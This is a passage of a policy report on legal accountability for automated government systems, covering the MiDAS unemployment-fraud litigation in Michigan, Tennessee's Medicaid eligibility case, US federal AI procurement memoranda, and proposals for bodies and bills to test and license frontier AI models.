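The contractors argued that automatic decision-making was a "myth" because MiDAS didn't use artificial intelligence. Judge David Lawson answered that the claimants had never alleged that it did. They objected to a rigid process that took their money without proper notice, and a modern AI system could do the same.

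The companies also blamed the agency. FAST said the state had told it what to build. Lawson wrote that following orders is no defence if there is reason to question them, and that there were many reasons here. CSG said it had no power over policy. Lawson accepted that advice alone might not make it liable, since the agency could ignore the advice, but CSG had also managed the project. Because the US Constitution mainly restrains governments, the claimants also had to show that the companies had acted as part of the state. In 2022 the district court found that they had, based on their contracts and how closely they worked with agency staff.

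These rulings only allowed the case to continue. No court decided how much of the harm either company had caused.

The officials left the case in stages. In March 2021 the district court dismissed three who had run collections and bankruptcy work, because nothing showed that they had approved the unlawful policies or forms. The remaining two, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established.

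The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for both officials in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Four years earlier, the same court had let the claims proceed because officials clearly may not cut off benefits without notice and a hearing. But the district court had since refused to let the claimants represent everyone MiDAS had accused. Only four claimants remained, and none had lost benefits that were still being paid. The state had taken their money months or years later, after sending notices and offering appeals, and no earlier case clearly prohibited that. The judges did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

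FAST and CSG settled in January 2024 for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both denied responsibility.

| Party | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment Insurance Agency | Wrote the rules, approved the forms, took the money | More than $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
| FAST | Built the system | Settled, with CSG, for $180,000 |
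| CSG | Advised the agency and managed the project | Settled, with FAST, for $180,000 |
| Moffett-Massey | Directed the agency from April 2014 | Qualified immunity; moved to "special projects" in 2017 |
| Geskey | Ran the policy unit | Qualified immunity |
| Three other managers | Ran collections and bankruptcy work | Dismissed for lack of evidence that they approved the policies |
| Tierney | Led the modernisation project | No longer a defendant by March 2021 |

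The contractors paid less than half of one percent of what the state paid. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because only four people were left to pay, and each received $45,000, far more than the state's claimants received on average. The court's refusal to certify a class probably saved the companies more money than any argument about who was to blame.

In Bovens's terms, the lawsuits got officials and companies to explain themselves under oath and led to some consequences, but produced hardly any judgement of what each had done. Taxpayers bore most of the cost. Michigan hired Deloitte in April 2023 to replace MiDAS for $78 million and expected the new system to be working by 2025. Its tax side was due to start in February 2026, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA closed 3 days next week for Presidents Day and system upgrade* (2026).

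### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Deloitte had also built the system that Tennessee uses to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. People who had lost their coverage sued in 2020. In August 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process, and the rights of disabled people. Among other errors, the system had put people in the wrong households and failed to load information about them.

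The claimants sued the head of the state's Medicaid agency but not Deloitte, which made the case simpler than Michigan's. Federal law makes the state agency responsible for Medicaid decisions, whoever writes the software. The claimants also mainly wanted the state to change its practices, so they did not have to work out each party's share of the damage. It took them about four and a half years to get a ruling on whether the state had broken the law. Cahoo and the other claimants in Michigan's federal case never got a ruling on that question.

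But a court order to fix a system can be hard for a state to carry out. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that states using Deloitte's eligibility systems could wait a long time for corrections and might have to pay extra for them. States also cannot simply switch these systems off, as Michigan's agency could with its automatic decisions once it wanted to, because the systems also give eligible people their coverage.

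### Longer supply chains

MiDAS had a short supply chain and written rules that a judge could read. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines systems that rely on several companies while they are running. A government department might buy a tool from one firm that runs on a second firm's model and a third firm's computers. The old problem of many hands now involves organisations that may know little about one another.

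The paper's most useful idea is the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a participant cannot see. Suppose a benefits agency uses a fraud tool built on another company's AI model. The model's developer updates it in March, and the tool's rate of false accusations rises from 2% to 4%, or from 1,000 to 2,000 in every 50,000 innocent claimants. The agency may eventually notice more appeals. The tool's vendor knows that the model changed but not what happened to the claimants. The developer knows what it changed, but perhaps not that anyone uses the model to look for benefit fraud.

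Each organisation in this example can explain its own part truthfully, as the contractor behind the Treasury's clearinghouse could, and still leave the claimant without an answer. Cobbe and colleagues also point out that companies which supply AI as an online service keep technical control of it but often use their terms of service to pass legal responsibility to the customer.

Modern AI could also make blame easier to assign in one respect. FAST could say that the agency had written the fraud rules, but a company that trains a model to detect fraud can't, because the agency didn't write the rules the model follows.

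### Federal rules on buying AI

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, keep people in charge and offer appeals. Agencies had until April 2026 to stop using any system that didn't meet these requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. These rules would have addressed most of what went wrong in Michigan, but they don't bind states. The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it might not cover even a federal copy of MiDAS.

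M-25-22 covers purchases, mostly under solicitations issued since October 2025. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them test and monitor what they buy, keep their data portable so they can change suppliers, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. An agency with such a contract could learn more about the supply chain behind what it buys.

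A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and it requires vendors to supply basic documentation about their models. The presidential order behind it calls for vendors that break these terms to pay for removing their models. An agency can easily check whether a vendor has supplied the documentation, but it will find it much harder to prove that a model is ideologically biased.

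There is little evidence yet that agencies can enforce any of this. The gaps Brookings found in the 2025 inventories are a bad sign, because an agency that cannot describe how it tests a system will struggle to show that a vendor's testing was inadequate. Those inventories came before the April 2026 deadline, so later ones may have fewer gaps. Older contracts without the new terms will stay in use for some time.

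### When a contract is clearer than a statute

A contract can still define a duty better than a statute. Legislators often use phrases such as "reasonable care" because a statute must cover thousands of different systems. A contract covers one system, so it can specify the test, the date, the person who receives the results and the penalty for failure.

In New York State, for example, the consulting company Guidehouse ran the emergency rent programme with a subcontractor, Nan McKay. Their contracts required cybersecurity testing before the launch. Neither company did it, and a security incident followed that the tests might have prevented, according to an analysis on LexBlog. In 2024 the two companies paid $11.3 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from contractors that bill it dishonestly (National Law Review's *Latest Cyber-Related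 FCA Settlement Underscores the Breadth of DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Focus*). That is more than sixty times what FAST and CSG paid.

The New York contracts worked for three reasons. Anyone could check whether the testing had taken place without arguing about what counts as a good test. The companies had also failed to do what the customer asked. Because the programme was federally funded, the US Justice Department could act even if the state did not want to.

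In Michigan the contractors had largely delivered what the agency ordered. FAST's contract required the form templates to meet federal and state "delivery requirements". The agency might have enforced that clause if FAST had come up with the notices on its own, but the agency had approved them, and suing FAST would have meant arguing that its own forms were unlawful. The claimants, who had the strongest reason to enforce the clause, were not parties to the contract.

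## Proposals to give the duty to a body that can perform it

Many bodies that oversee AI lack the powers or records they need to catch mistakes, unlike Michigan's unemployment agency, which had what it needed to catch its own. Reformers in the United States have suggested four remedies. The government could rebuild an agency that already does the work, bring in outside technical assessors, create a regulator by statute, or license private organisations to check developers.

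| Remedy | Legal authority | Capacity | Access | Operational role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an existing agency | Unchanged | Better, if Congress pays | Mostly voluntary | Yes |
| Add federally funded research centres | Unchanged | Better, if they have staff to spare | Still voluntary | Yes, for technical work |
| Create a regulator | Yes | Only if Congress pays | Yes | Not at first |
| License private verifiers | Only if the law also lets someone act on their findings | Better, but the licensing office needs experts too | Yes, if the law compels developers | A few small organisations |

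### Rebuilding CISA and the testing centre

Critics of the Treasury's clearinghouse wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed expanding the agency's role by adding AI to the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors and making CISA responsible for the new sector's cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote ARI's report, pointed to CISA's statutory mission, its work with eight existing sectors, and its experience with problems that cross industries.

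These are good reasons to think CISA has the operational role, but the plan would also give it more to do. Companies in a critical sector can get incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence from the government, often for free. CISA would have to provide much of this after losing about a third of its staff. If the new duty arrived before the new staff, the plan would again assign a duty to a body that can't carry it out. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, also predicted a turf war over who leads on AI security.

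Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a similar proposal in June, a bill to put the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and authorise funding for it. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the Commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to establish the centre. A statute would protect the centre from a president who wanted to abolish it, but Congress would still have to provide the authorised money in a separate spending law.

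More money would help CISA more than it would help the testing centre. Disclosing software flaws depends mainly on cooperation, so an agency with enough analysts and good relationships can do it well. A better-funded testing centre would still have to ask for access to each model, and could not stop the release of one that failed its tests.

### Research centres as outside assessors

The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the position to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the classified standards. It names four candidates, including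 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which hosted the clearinghouse's original reporting platform. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

The Federation argues that the centres would be independent because their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. This is an advantage over auditors whom developers pay. But the centres rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that called the NSA's benchmark badly designed would be criticising a branch of its main customer. The department was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic in 2026, so Anthropic might not see a centre that depends on Pentagon funding as neutral.

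The centres would therefore be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. Another agency could pay for the assessments, as the rules for these centres allow, and Congress could receive the results directly.

The Federation accepts that an extra step takes time and money, but calls this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those staff may not have time for the extra work, however. One critic of the clearinghouse said that the SEI's coordination team had too little funding for the analysts that job needed. The centres could review the benchmark before any model arrived, but if they also tested each model, the work would use up part of the government's 30 days.

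The proposal's other half is easier to carry out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to hand out access as a favour. NIST routinely writes public criteria and needs no new power to publish these.

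### Three bills in Congress

Neither remedy gives anyone the power to make a developer cooperate. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. By early December 2026, its members had made three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

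| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revision of a July bill | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Rules for models | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding safety standards |
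| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Staff and funding | July text: an under secretary, with no money authorised | Unclear | Unclear |
| Start | July text: regulations due in 180 days, developers' main duties in a year | Unclear | Most measures after 18 months |
| Before the regulator is ready | July text: developers' duties begin even if regulations are late | Unclear | Emergency orders available almost at once |

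The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new office broad duties without matching funding or hiring powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that one line in the definitions creates the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill gives this official nearly all the work, including writing rules for developers' safety frameworks, licensing verifiers, and reviewing incident reports. A June draft had given these tasks to the existing testing centre, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay experts above the normal federal scale. The July version had neither provision and included only a narrow right to charge fees. It is unclear whether the revised bill restores the funding and hiring powers.

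The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also requires the under secretary to follow the usual rule-making procedure, which means publishing a proposal and considering comments. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the main rules would be due by 28 August. An under secretary who took office in June would have less than three months to hire staff and issue them. Delay would do less damage than in Europe, because the bill itself lists what a developer's framework must contain. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could also enforce them, so enforcement would not depend only on the federal office.

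MONITOR would make developers bear the consequences if the regulator is short of staff. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can release its model when the government runs out of time, but a licensing law would require the developer to wait. Companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for more examiners, though they might lobby for easier tests instead.

SAFE AI does the most to address access. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff used them internally, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were still in testing. The Commerce Department could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities. Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies, at an assumed $300,000 each, would cost $15 million a year, 50% more than the testing centre's whole budget. The Institute for Security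 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different plan to make release depend on testing, and argues that such a requirement binds only in proportion to the centre's capacity.

The 18-month wait gives the regulator time to hire, but Hashim and colleagues consider it SAFE AI's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. During the wait, the Commerce secretary could halt a model in an emergency without the new standards or the embedded evaluators. That would resemble June 2026, when the department, with no published test, barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. But the secretary would have a power that Congress designed for the purpose. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers.

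None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Private verifiers

Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess developers. California legislators have considered a similar idea in SB 813, though the bill's current status is unclear. The White House AI task force has acted without a statute, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

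Supporters of licensing independent testers think a market would build capacity faster than a government office could. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that funding the federal centre would not be enough because nobody yet knows how much testing is needed to show that a model is safe. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing could give them guaranteed work and attract investment.

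However, the market would be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent at that scale. With so few customers, a verifier whose only income was $10 million a year from each of two developers would lose half of it if one left after a bad report. Even without a bribe, that risk could lead the verifier to decide doubtful cases in the developer's favor.

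Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out a bonus for a good result, but a developer unhappy with the results could still hire a different evaluator the next year. The draft would also require evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, which would make the worst findings harder to hide.

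FRONTIER's July text has stronger safeguards. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before anyone found out, unless the regulator checked its work.

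The regulator would also need experts to grant the licences, because each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. An office that could not judge these evaluations would have trouble judging the companies that sell them. Under New York City's hiring law, which does not require auditors to be licensed, one auditor used randomly generated scores.

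The best way to address the conflict of interest is probably to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. Private verifiers could then supply the staff without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

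### Finding a mismatch before it causes harm

Legislators could also catch a mismatch early by requiring a capacity statement, in which the chosen body lists the staff, money, powers and access it would need and how much of each it has. California came close with SB 53, because the attorney general's department estimated the staff it needed. But legislators then moved the incident reports to the emergency office, whose costs nobody had estimated. FRONTIER's duties also moved to a new office between drafts, but the money did not. A capacity statement is therefore useful only if somebody must redo it whenever the duty moves to another body.

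Agencies may exaggerate their needs to get a bigger budget, or understate them to please a minister, so an outside auditor should check their figures. The EU AI Act leaves each member state to judge those figures for itself.

A funding trigger would delay a duty until the money arrived. This would be fairer to the agency, but it would let opponents stop a law by refusing to fund it. American coal miners might have waited even longer for dust inspections under such a rule. European legislators avoided a similar risk by choosing fixed dates for the high-risk rules.

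A trigger is safer if some protection remains in place during the wait. In the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the July FRONTIER bill, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. State laws would then still protect people if the federal office were slow. American drug law uses a trigger to protect a regulator's budget. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, but the Food and Drug Administration can keep the fees only if Congress's own funding for the agency stays above a set level. This prevents Congress from replacing its funding with the fees.

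A public tracker would list each duty, its deadline and whether the body had met it. There is some evidence that this helps with neglected paperwork, since several US agencies posted missing AI inventories or explanations after the Stanford researchers published their count. Tracking works less well when an agency disagrees or cannot act alone. Congress's auditors follow up their recommendations in public, yet agencies were slow to carry out those on AI. Most EU states were still missing an authority in June 2026, even though a nonprofit was tracking their appointments.

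A tracker that recorded only deadlines would also have missed the problem at the American testing centre, which kept working on a flat budget while its duties grew. For each duty, the tracker would need to list the staff in post and the money received. Published figures for the Pentagon's AI oversight office, for example, showed that seven of its ten positions were empty.
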